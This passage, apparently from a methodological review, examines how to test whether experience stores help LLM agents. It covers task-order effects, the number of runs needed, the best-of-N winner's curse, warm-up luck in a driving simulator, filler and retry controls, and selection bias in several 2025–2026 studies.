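When an agent has no store, each task starts afresh, so $\rho$ is zero and the average becomes more precise as the number of tasks grows. A store can make $\rho$ positive, which multiplies the variance of the average by $1 + (n - 1)\rho$ for a run of $n$ tasks. This factor is called the design effect. In a run of 300 tasks, a correlation of only 0.01, too weak to notice between any two tasks, gives a design effect of 3.99 and so doubles the standard deviation of the average.

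*AdMem* (2026) compares several stores on 707 tasks and reports that a store of workflows did significantly worse than its baseline. This result would lose its significance at a design effect of 4.2. The paper calls an effect that large implausible for a stream of a few hundred tasks, because most of the variance would have to come from a task's position in the stream. By the formula above, however, a correlation of only 0.011 produces a design effect of 4.2 in a stream of 300 tasks. The paper adds, more soundly, that the right experiment is to repeat the stream in different orders.

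*DMV-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory for images, reports two 95 percent intervals for one system's score. Treating every question as independent gave an interval of 35.2 to 36.4 percent. Resampling whole chains of questions that shared a store gave an interval of 31.3 to 39.4 percent, almost seven times as wide.

The unit of analysis is therefore the run, so five runs of 800 tasks each give five observations of a store's effect, not 4,000.

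### Two stores on three web benchmarks

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* is the fullest study of this problem. In it, Ye and colleagues retested Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines, and ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons. Both agents ran on GPT-5-mini, with better surrounding software than in the original tests. The researchers used three benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks also involve images, and SCUBA, which has 267 tasks in the business software Salesforce. They ran every condition three times, each time from an empty store. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, they also repeated this with two random task orders, Shuffle-1 and Shuffle-2.

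The table shows average scores in percent. The SCUBA figures include partial credit.

| Benchmark and order | No store | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, Shuffle-1 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, Shuffle-2 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, Shuffle-1 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
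| VisualWebArena, Shuffle-2 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA | 49.6 | 50.1 | 51.1 |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if the store had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23 percent of the time. After Ye and colleagues added three more runs of each condition, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell to 0.07, so there may be a small real effect. The ReasoningBank paper had reported a gain of 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Ye and colleagues used the same model, the score rose from 49.0 to 51.0. Chance could explain the difference, but the two tests also used different agent software and somewhat different sets of tasks.

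Task order affects scores much more than run-to-run variation does. WebArena's default order runs from easy tasks to hard ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, both agents with a store scored 4 to 6 points lower than the same agent without one. Task difficulty can't explain this, because the tasks were the same. Chance can't explain it either. The published p-values imply that a whole-benchmark score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1 point.

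The effect of shuffling the tasks varied by site and benchmark. On tasks from the code-hosting site, ReasoningBank solved 59.3 percent in the default order and 45.7 percent under Shuffle-1, compared with 53.9 percent without a store. On the forum tasks, its score did not drop. On VisualWebArena, it did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. The WebArena pattern also appeared with two other models. Under Shuffle-1, ReasoningBank scored 1.0 point below the no-store baseline with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.6 points below it with GPT-OSS-120B.

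Ye and colleagues also argue that a store amplifies the variation between runs. They compared each store with the no-store agent on separate groups of tasks, and the spread between runs was larger with the store in 17 of 24 cases. If stores had no effect on the spread and the cases were independent, 17 or more would come out this way about 3 percent of the time. The real probability is higher because both stores are compared with the same no-store runs, so a baseline that happened to vary little counts twice.

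Three runs are also too few to measure a spread. A 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to more than six times that value. In the tests with other models, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or half of the cases overall. I expect stores to amplify variation because of how they work, and the robot case shows that they can, but these counts are weak evidence that they generally do.

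The results do show that single runs are unreliable with or without a store. ReasoningBank's best and worst runs were 10.4 points apart on the 48 WebArena tasks that involve several sites, and 13.2 points apart on the forum tasks with GPT-OSS-120B.

### The map-distance formula

Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons to find out what went wrong. WebArena's map site doesn't always load a route in time. When it didn't, the agent sometimes instead used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere.

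In one task, the agent had to check whether a car can reach Duquesne University from Pittsburgh's airport within an hour. It took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated a straight-line distance of 21.7 kilometers, multiplied by 1.3 to estimate the road distance, and answered yes. The checker only tested for the word "yes", so the agent passed. The agent then saved a lesson recommending this method whenever the route planner fails.

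The method gives only a rough estimate, so it fails on tasks that ask for the exact distance or driving time. Whether and when an agent first saved the lesson seemed to depend on chance. The earlier an agent saved it, the more often it retrieved the lesson in later tasks. So a slow page early in a run can change how the agent handles map tasks for the rest of that run.

Ye and colleagues suggest that underspecification is part of the cause, meaning that the tasks and the environment don't make clear what the agent should do or can do. In one task, a user with a jaw-clenching problem asked the agent to show something that could help. The benchmark's correct answer was a mouth guard from the shopping site, but the agent gave general medical advice. After failing, it saved a lesson about gathering details from patients before offering guidance. Agents also stored advice to use programming interfaces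 that the test environment lacked, or to ask for confirmation when no user was there to answer.

This may also explain why the default order helped. If easy tasks come first, most early episodes succeed, and the first lessons describe what worked. In a shuffled order, more of the early lessons are guesses about failures. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The researchers tested three fixes, all of which give more information to the model that writes the lessons. That model received the benchmark's scoring criteria and the score after each task, a record of which clicks and text entries had failed, and instructions to write about site navigation and avoid the unsupported strategies. Together, these raised ReasoningBank's score under Shuffle-1 from 49.8 to 52.7 and its score under Shuffle-2 by 1.1 points, without lowering it in the default order. The researchers calculated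 that this recovered 31 percent of the loss. The agent still scored lower than it did with no store, and the other 69 percent of the loss remains unexplained. Outside a benchmark, an agent would rarely have scoring criteria to learn from, so the practical benefit could be smaller.

### Other evidence on task order

Some stores seem less sensitive to task order. *EASE* (2026) reports results for six orders of the same 120 household tasks in ALFWorld. Scores ranged from 54.2 to 57.5 percent, a difference of four tasks. The model that maintained the store in this test had been specially trained for the job, which may have helped.

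*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports a wider range for a store called MemCryst. Over four random orders of 600 ALFWorld tasks, the agent scored between 57.5 and 63.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Since the agent ran through each order only once, these results can't separate the effect of order from chance.

Grouping similar tasks can help too. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when tasks were grouped by scenario and 39.6 when they came in random order. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. Holding back new trajectories until there were five of the same type, then writing them to the store as a batch, recovered 45 percent of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A default order that happens to group similar tasks could therefore make a store look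 better than it is, even if the tasks don't run from easy to hard.

Starting with easy tasks isn't always best. Wei and colleagues tested both easy-first and hard-first orders, and their most elaborate agent reached success rates of up to 94 percent when the hard tasks came first. They suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better to easy ones than the reverse. This is plausible for an agent that can solve hard tasks from the start, but a weaker agent would fail at first and have little of value to store.

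### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose that a store really adds 1.5 points and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, both with the store and without it. We want an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain with a test at the 5 percent significance level. The usual formula for the number of runs per condition is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 2^2}{1.5^2} \approx 28$$

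where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the gain we hope to detect. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The test thus needs 28 runs with the store and 28 without. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one WebArena run with GPT-5-mini at about $25, so all 56 runs would cost about $1,400. With a more expensive model, the cost could be many times higher.

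The number of runs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation and the size of the gain because the formula squares both. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, as the WebArena p-values suggest for the full benchmark, about 10 runs per condition are enough. If the gain is 5 points and the standard deviation is 2, about three runs are enough, which is why Ye and colleagues could detect the damage from shuffling but not ReasoningBank's small gain. The same formula gives the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for agents without stores. With their typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

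Comparing agents task by task can let researchers detect smaller differences from the same number of runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the benchmark containing only a sample of possible questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, and comparing two models on the same questions reduces data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant if neither technique is used, but only 2 to 4 points if both are.

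Wang's calculation assumes that a model answers each question independently. With a store, a single early accident can change the results of many later tasks, so the improvement will be smaller. Repeating runs also can't reduce data noise. If the aim is to show that a store helps with office tasks in general, 28 runs of the same 50 tasks can't establish whether those 50 are typical.

### Reporting the best of ten variants

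Developers usually try several versions of a store, with different instructions for writing lessons, numbers of retrieved entries and search methods, and then publish the version with the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each runs once. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the winner will appear on average 3.1 points better than it is, which is twice the gain that ReasoningBank showed on WebArena.

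Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give corresponding figures of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. A common shortcut for N candidates is $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses it to estimate how much a company gains by testing several private versions of a model on a public ranking and keeping the best score. For ten variants the shortcut gives 2.15, which is too high because, as Hu and Tang point out, it is accurate only for large numbers of candidates.

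The bias can be much larger when the test is small and developers reuse it. Hu and Tang let models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep a new version whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that had not been used for selection removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

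For an experience store, the equivalent is to choose the best variant, then rerun it from an empty store and report only the new runs. If the developer also tuned the no-store baseline, it needs new runs too. Publishing the number of variants tried lets readers judge the risk.

Testing one store in many places can also produce significant results by chance. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) plans 228 comparisons between agents with and without memory. If memory had no effect anywhere, about 11 would still reach the 5 percent significance level. The analysis therefore adjusts for the number of comparisons.

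### Shuffling, repeating and pairing runs

A sound test starts with several random task orders, saved so that every store can be tested on the same ones. The no-store agent also needs several runs, with the tasks in any order.

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to use many orders once each than a few orders many times. If there are $K$ orders with $m$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

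$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{Km}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{order}}$ is the variance due to task order and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs with the same order. Twelve runs reduce the second term equally however we arrange them, but only more orders reduce the first. Repeating some of the orders is still worthwhile if researchers want to know how much of the variation comes from order. MemCryst's four results would have been easier to interpret with a second run of each.

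Pairing matters when researchers compare two stores. *EvoWeave* (2026) gives every store an empty start and the same order of tasks. This is fair in the sense that no store gets an easier stream, but one order could still suit one store better than another. Using several shared orders deals with this and can also make the comparison much more precise. Suppose two stores produce these scores:

| Order | Store A | Store B | Difference |
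|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| 5 | 56 | 54 | 2 |

Store A is better by 1.8 points on average. The standard error of this difference is 2.0 points if we ignore the pairing, which makes the result look like noise, but 0.4 points if we use the five paired differences, which puts store A clearly ahead. Pairing helps here because both stores did badly on orders 2 and 4. It helps little when an order's effect on one store is unrelated to its effect on the other.

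Researchers sometimes try to pair runs by giving them the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. *mini-psych-agent* warns that matching seeds doesn't produce identical trajectories. Once one agent acts differently, its environment responds differently, and the two runs diverge.

The margin of error should be calculated from whole runs or, where tasks form separate chains, from whole chains. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), which tests an agent on tasks in chains of five episodes, compares conditions on identical tasks and resamples whole chains. Its hypotheses were public before the experiments began, which prevents the researchers from picking the most favorable comparison afterwards.

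A study should publish the score of every run as well as the average. A company that deploys an agent gets only one run, which may be much worse than the average. If one store raises the agent's score by 3 points on average but lowers it by 8 in a bad run, the company may reasonably prefer another that always raises it by 2.

### When a fixed order is part of the method

Some tasks have a natural order, and shuffling them would make the test less realistic. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) runs an agent through the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 code repositories, and orders the tasks within each repository by the date of the original code change. An agent that maintained the software would meet them in that order, and shuffling could show it later versions of the code before earlier ones.

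However, there is no real-world order for alternating between the 12 repositories. The designers tried to put tasks with useful lessons before related tasks in other repositories, and succeeded for 55 of 66 pairs. This is sensible for studying whether agents use relevant lessons, but it gives the store more opportunities to help than a random mixture would. The four runs per configuration measure chance variation and can't show how much the arrangement contributed.

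A developer can also choose the order of tasks. In SEAR, the robot agents began with the easiest family of tasks. Starting with easy tasks is a legitimate part of the method if the developer will also control the order in use, for example by giving a new agent a week of easy practice before it serves customers. The developer must also be able to rank new tasks by difficulty without seeing how the agent performs on the test. If customers decide the order, an easy-to-hard benchmark gives the agent an advantage it won't have in deployment.

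Shuffled runs are worth adding even when the curriculum is legitimate. If a store raises the agent's score by 4 points with the curriculum and lowers it by 5 without it, the developer knows that the practice week is essential.

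## Lucky warm-up experience and the effect of added text

An agent's gain from stored experience may depend on which experiences happened to be stored. It may also come from the added text, largely regardless of its content. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) tested both possibilities on agents that drive a simulated car.

### Ten warm-up sets in a driving simulator

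The main task was a highway merge. Once per simulated second, GPT-4o-mini read a description of the surrounding traffic and chose an action, such as slowing down or keeping its speed. The main score was the share of episodes without a collision.

Each agent drove eight warm-up episodes while adding to its store. Jia and Li then froze the stores and tested every agent on the same 100 new episodes. The model, the scene description and the basic prompt stayed the same, so only the store varied.

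They compared two main designs. One was their own copy of DiLu, a published driving agent that stores scenes as text, adds lessons after crashes and retrieves the scenes most similar to the current one. The other was TG-Mem, a new design that stores each episode as a graph of cars, lanes and movements.

With the first warm-up set, the DiLu copy scored 0.67 and TG-Mem scored 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the agent without a store. TG-Mem avoided a collision in 24 test episodes where the agent without a store crashed, and crashed in 9 where that agent didn't. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.041 for TG-Mem and 0.073 for the DiLu copy. Many studies would have used only this warm-up set and reported that memory makes driving safer.

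Jia and Li instead repeated the test with nine more warm-up sets, with no episodes shared between sets. The DiLu copy scored between 0.11 and 0.37 on these and TG-Mem between 0.08 and 0.48, all below the no-store baseline. Over all ten sets, each store lowered the score by about 0.20 on average, with 95 percent intervals of roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

A sign test shows how unlikely this pattern is if a store is as likely to help as to hurt. Each warm-up set is then like a coin toss, and the chance of at most one success in ten is

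$$P(\text{at most 1 of 10}) = \frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 0.011$$

The test uses only the direction of each result, so it needs no assumption about how scores are distributed. It treats the ten comparisons as independent, although all of them use the same no-store score of 0.51, so an unusually lucky baseline could have biased all ten. A lucky baseline can't explain the results for the DiLu copy, because all nine new scores were below 0.41, the lower end of the baseline's 95 percent interval.

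The p-value of 0.041 was misleading because it accounted for luck in the test episodes but not in the warm-up. The interval for the average effect implies that the gain varied between warm-up sets with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Chance in 100 test episodes produces only about 0.05. Researchers should therefore treat the warm-up set as a random factor: they draw several sets, measure the gain $g_k$ for each, and base the margin of error on how much those gains differ. With $K$ sets,

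$$\text{SE}(\bar g) = \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the gains. Testing each store on 1,000 episodes instead of 100 would barely reduce this error, but using more warm-up sets would. Like the number of runs in the previous section, $K$ has to grow quickly as the gain gets smaller.

Eight episodes can matter this much because they can change the agent's driving style. In another test, the car ahead sometimes braked hard, and the agent had to avoid it without falling too far behind schedule. With the first warm-up set, the DiLu copy drove aggressively and crashed in every dangerous episode. With the second, it drove so timidly that it ran out of time in every episode, dangerous or harmless.

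More warm-up episodes made the scores depend less on luck but showed no benefit. The DiLu copy scored 0.67 after one set of eight episodes and 0.28 after another. With 40 episodes per set, the scores were 0.54 and 0.60, and neither differed significantly from the baseline.

Jia and Li also tried condensing the warm-up into a rulebook of at most eight rules, which the agent saw at every decision. The rulebook scored 0.97 or 0.98 on each of the first five sets, so its performance appeared not to depend on luck. Before testing five more sets, they wrote down that a single score below that of the best irrelevant text would refute this. The new scores were 0.98, 0.33, 0.03, 0.78 and 0.23. Condensing removed much of the noise from what the agent read, but the rulebook could still preserve a bad driving style as thoroughly as a good one.

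*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reports a milder form of the same problem. Five stores of successful trajectories, all built by the same procedure, produced noticeably different success rates on database tasks. Randomness in the model's output led to different early trajectories, which the agent then imitated in later ones. On average, the stores still raised success from 75 to 79 percent on the database tasks and from 73 to 89 percent on the household chores of ALFWorld.

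A developer can exploit the variation. Sarukkai and colleagues grew several stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, judging them only on practice tasks. This is legitimate as long as the test tasks play no part in the choice, but it multiplies the amount of practice required by the number of stores.

### Irrelevant text and a line about caution

TG-Mem used 1,038 tokens per decision, and the agent without a store used 210. Jia and Li ran a filler control to test whether the extra length mattered. Their main filler was a fixed, irrelevant passage with a note that the model could safely ignore it, which brought the total to 1,037 tokens.

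The agent with this filler scored 0.80, significantly better than with either store, even on the warm-up set where the stores did best. With three other fillers, it scored between 0.59 and 0.73, a range that includes the scores with both stores. Removing the note that the filler text was safe to ignore lowered the score by 0.24 with one kind of content and by 0.05 with another.

With the 15-token instruction "drive defensively; when uncertain, prefer SLOWER", the agent scored 0.98, higher than with any of these. It slowed down in 99.9 percent of its decisions. A script that always slows down, with no language model, also scored 0.98.

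Counting collisions therefore rewards an agent for moving very slowly. Jia and Li added a caution-adjusted score, which requires an episode to have no collision, no timeout and an average speed of at least 90 percent of the no-store agent's.

| Agent | No collision | Caution-adjusted | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 0.51 | 0.40 | 24.2 |
| DiLu copy, first warm-up set | 0.67 | 0.67 | 25.6 |
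| TG-Mem, first warm-up set | 0.66 | 0.45 | 23.2 |
| Its own last few observations, no store | 0.75 | 0.31 | 22.5 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.80 | 0.29 | 22.3 |
| Rulebook, best warm-up sets | 0.97–0.98 | 0.00 | 21.0 |

The filler prevented crashes by making the agent brake earlier, but the agent then did worse than the no-store agent on the stricter score, which measures whether it gets through the merge safely and at a reasonable speed. With the first warm-up set, the DiLu copy was both faster and safer than the no-store agent, so its gain there did not come only from caution.

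That gain still depended on the warm-up set. An episode with a collision counts as a failure on both scores, so on the other nine sets the DiLu copy's caution-adjusted score was at most 0.37, its best collision-free rate, compared with 0.40 for the no-store agent.

These results come from one simulator and mostly from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, every agent avoided collisions in at least 90 percent of merges, so a store could improve little. In tests of only 20 episodes each, the DiLu copy gained 0.40 when the agent decided every two seconds and lost 0.30 when it decided three times a second. The average effect of −0.20 is therefore weak evidence about other agents. The case for repeating the warm-up still applies to them, because a test with one warm-up set can't show how much the result depends on that set.

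### When the copy of a rival is faulty

Jia and Li's first copy of DiLu had a fault and scored 0.375, which made their own design, TG-Mem, look far better at 0.66. After they fixed the copy, it scored 0.67 and TG-Mem's advantage disappeared.

This kind of mistake is easy to make because designers often rebuild competing systems inside their own software, and they have more reason to investigate a bad score from their own system than from a rival's. Even a comparison that uses the same model, tasks and random seeds won't show that the rebuilt system is broken.

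One way to check a copy is to give it situations the original system has already handled and count how often it makes the same decisions. Jia and Li did this for a copy of RESPOND, another driving agent, which represents nearby traffic as a grid. The copy reproduced 51 percent of the decisions and 49 percent of the grid cells. It scored 0.14 on the merge, and Jia and Li draw no conclusion about RESPOND from that score. Another check is to run the copy on a test for which the original's designers published a score. If the copy scores well below that, its score on a new test is weak evidence about the original.

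### Coding tasks with experience known to help

Eight random driving episodes may not contain much worth learning. *VibeMemBench* (2026) instead uses experience that has already helped an agent on the task being tested. It has 111 coding tasks from 90 software projects. Each task comes with a short record, based on earlier work in the same project, that gives the type of bug, its cause, how the agent fixed it and a reusable lesson.

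The designers found these records with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then gave them to five others. Each model attempted every task four times with the record and four times without it. Three of the models also attempted the tasks with an irrelevant passage in place of the record. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed the project's tests.

| Model | No record | Useful record | Irrelevant passage |
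|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8 | 80.4 | – |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8 | 74.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1 | 80.2 | – |

The records added between 0 and 4.5 points across the five models, and each model's 95 percent interval includes zero. The largest gain, with Kimi-K2.7-Code, has an interval of −0.2 to +9.5. The results are compatible with a modest benefit or none, and they are not independent because all five models were tested on the same 111 tasks.

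The agents also took between 2 and 11 fewer steps per attempt with the records, but this is weak evidence of learning because the irrelevant passage also shortened attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 3.2 fewer steps with the irrelevant passage and 2.7 fewer with the useful record. GLM-5 took 7.8 fewer with the irrelevant passage and 10.9 fewer with the useful record.

The benchmark also tests four existing memory systems: Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM. Each received the project's history, built its own store and retrieved one entry per task. Across three models, eleven of the twelve combinations did no better than the same model without a store. The exception was MemoryOS with GLM-5, which gained 2.0 points, well within chance. Only Mem0 with GLM-5 had an interval entirely below zero, so there is stronger evidence that these systems failed to help than that they did harm.

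The form of the entries was part of the difficulty. For one task in the networking library aiohttp, the useful record was five lines long, but A-MEM retrieved 334 lines from work on a different issue, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from four successes in four attempts to none.

### Choosing tasks by their observed benefit

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model used to select the records, succeeded in 192 of 444 attempts without a record and 349 of 444 with one, a rise of 35 percentage points. This rise can't be used to estimate the value of experience, because the designers kept a task only if some record had improved the result in those same attempts.

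Suppose that a record is useless and the model solves a task half the time whatever it reads. Let $X$ be the number of successes in four attempts with the record and $Y$ the number in four attempts without it. Then

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.36, \qquad E\!\left[\frac{X-Y}{4}\,\Big|\,X>Y\right] \approx 0.38$$

So 36 percent of such tasks would pass the selection, and on those tasks the useless record would seem to add 38 points. Trying several records per task and keeping the best makes a lucky pass even more likely. *VibeMemBench* reports the 35 points only as an audit of the selection.

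The gains of 0 to 4.5 points don't have this flaw, because they come from new attempts by other models. Selection still affects how to interpret them, though. The designers looked for tasks with relevant history, even comparing the correct fixes to find similar ones, and the model that wrote each record saw a description of the task it was meant to help with, so an ordinary task would probably gain less. But some of the 111 records must have passed by luck, and these dilute the effect of the useful ones.

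A similar problem affects the paper's advice to add experience only where a model struggles. This advice rests on a finding that records helped on tasks the model had failed at least once without a store, and hurt on tasks it had solved four times out of four. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. A model that solves a task 80 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance of four successes in a row, but it will still average 3.2 successes in the next four attempts.

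Luck in the no-store attempts affects both comparisons equally, so including the irrelevant passage lets us separate luck from benefit. The table shows the change in the number of successful attempts.

| Model | Tasks failed at least once: record | Same tasks: irrelevant passage | Tasks always solved: record | Same tasks: irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +26 | +7 | −26 | −22 |
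| GLM-5 | +25 | +10 | −14 | −13 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | +31 | +6 | −11 | −9 |

On tasks the models had always solved, the useful records did barely more harm than the irrelevant passage. On the other tasks, the records did clearly better than the passage, by 15 to 25 successful attempts. This is the best evidence in the study that the content of the records helped, although it comes from an unplanned comparison.

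The designers also tried to repair 62 cases in which a retrieved entry had done harm. Deleting lines that looked like instructions recovered 0.60 successes per four attempts, compared with 0.48 for deleting the same number of other lines at random. They concluded that the amount of text itself had caused the damage. But they had picked these cases for their bad results and did not rerun the original entries, so some recovery would have occurred even if the deletions did nothing.

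*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) identifies the same risk in a study of skill libraries. The study kept 38 combinations of task and model in which every skill had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. Enlarging the library to 202 skills then lowered the success rate by 21 points. The paper doesn't state whether the study used separate runs to choose the combinations and to measure the drop. If it used the same runs, part of the drop came from choosing combinations that had done well by luck. Measuring the effect in fresh runs would remove this bias, as it does when picking the best of several variants.

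### Why filler helped in one study and not in the other

Irrelevant text raised the driving agent's score by 0.29 and slightly lowered the coding agents' scores, though the drop could be due to chance. The two studies added very different amounts of text. The driving filler made the prompt about five times as long, and the model read it before every decision. The coding filler was six everyday sentences, in attempts that used more than a million tokens on average. *VibeMemBench* notes that this filler was not matched in length to the real records, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of length, and it describes a matched version as a stricter test.

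The tasks also differ. In the merge task, braking more readily prevents most collisions, so anything that makes the model more likely to brake raises the score, whereas software bugs can't be fixed by a general tendency like this. The coding study also used much stronger models, which may be harder to distract.

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *SkillCenter* how much the task matters. They gave four models short programming and data problems, along with either skills retrieved by keyword search or irrelevant skills of the same length. On problems the models could already mostly solve, the retrieved skills never beat the irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87 percent with no added text, 84 percent with irrelevant skills and 83 percent with retrieved ones.

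The result was different when a problem depended on an arbitrary rule that the model could not know, such as a made-up checksum. The models solved none of these problems with irrelevant skills, but 72 to 100 percent with the one skill that stated the rule. Although the models answered in a single step, without tools, the same should hold for agents, since the shop's agent could not learn from filler that status 9 means a canceled order.

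A filler control is therefore most important when an agent could improve by changing its general behavior, for example by being more careful, checking its work or finishing sooner. It matters less when success requires a particular fact, though it is still an easy way to confirm that the fact made the difference.

The effect of irrelevant text may also depend on the model. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents could find only general-purpose skills that didn't fit their tasks. Kimi's score fell from 21.8 to 19.8 percent and Qwen's from 20.5 to 19.7, while the stronger Claude stayed 3 points above its baseline. The drops are small, so this is only weak evidence.

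### Versions of the control

Researchers can replace the stored experience in several ways, and each version tests for something different.

| Control | What the agent reads | What it means if the store does better |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filler | Irrelevant text of the same length, in the same place | A longer prompt is not the whole explanation |
| Unrelated experience | Lessons in the same format from another kind of work | Text that looks like advice is not enough |
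| Shuffled experience | Entries from the same store, chosen for a different task | Matching entries to tasks helps |
| Cut-off experience | Part of the original record, cut to the length of the condensed version | Condensing works better than cutting |
| Plain instruction | One general sentence, such as a request to be careful | The lessons do more than change the agent's attitude |

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) compared real skills with advice about office supplies, written in the same format and within 1 percent of their length. Huang used this advice instead of random strings, which might have distracted the models in an unrealistic way. Across 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations, the success rate was 68.3 percent with no skill, 67.5 percent with the real skill and 66.9 percent with the office advice. Huang calls the office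 advice a control rather than a harmless placebo because unrelated instructions can still affect a model.

Filler that resembles information about the current task is especially risky. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced the facts in a summary of the agent's situation with invented, irrelevant ones, keeping the format, position and length. The agent then made 18 percent more lookups than it did with no summary, perhaps because it was trying to verify facts that made no sense. If an agent does better with a store than with such filler, the reason may only be that the filler hurt its performance. The comparison must include a no-store baseline to detect this.

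Shuffled experience is a stricter control than unrelated text because the entries come from the right domain. Suppose someone asks the shop's agent about April revenue, and the software supplies the notes it retrieved for a question about shipping. If the agent does just as well, the search isn't contributing much. But the notes may still be useful, since any of them could mention that prices are in cents. Shuffling tests the selection of entries, so it can't by itself show that a store is worthless. Deliberately corrupting entries is a different test, covered in the section on whether agents use their stores.

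Cutting records short tests whether it is worth having a model condense them. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) kept either the last or the first part of each record, with the same number of tokens as a model-written summary. Keeping the last part raised the paper's measure of usefulness by 0.08 and keeping the first part lowered it by 0.02, but neither change was clearly different from zero. The effect of keeping the last part depended on whether it still contained the information the task needed. The gain was 0.31 in the 29 percent of cases where it did, and −0.01 in the rest.

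To write a plain instruction, the researcher needs to know what kind of behavior the store encourages. Comparing actions with and without the store can reveal this, as it did for braking in the driving study. The researcher then instructs the agent directly, in one sentence, to behave that way. If that sentence raises the score as much as hundreds of stored lessons do, it achieves the same result more predictably and with fewer resources.

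## Repeated attempts, extra computation and leaked answers

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran agents with an experience store three times over 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches, documents and calculations. The store started empty and grew after each graded task. A task counted as solved once the agent had answered it correctly in any pass. By this measure, accuracy was 56.4 percent after one pass, 67.9 percent after two and 74.6 percent after three. An agent without a store scored 52.1 percent in its only pass.

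Li and colleagues say themselves that this baseline does not control for repeated attempts. To see how much that could matter, let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent without a store solves task $i$ on any one attempt. If attempts are independent, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The result depends heavily on how the chances are spread over the tasks, as these percentages show:

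| Agent | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store, every task has a 52% chance | 52 | 77 | 89 |
| No store, half the tasks have 90% and half 14% | 52 | 62.5 | 68 |
| No store, each task always or never solved | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| XferAgent, measured | 56.4 | 67.9 | 74.6 |

If the first row is right, the agent did much worse with the store than it would have with plain retries, whereas if the second is right, the store added about 5 or 6 points. The only way to tell which is right is to measure a retry control.

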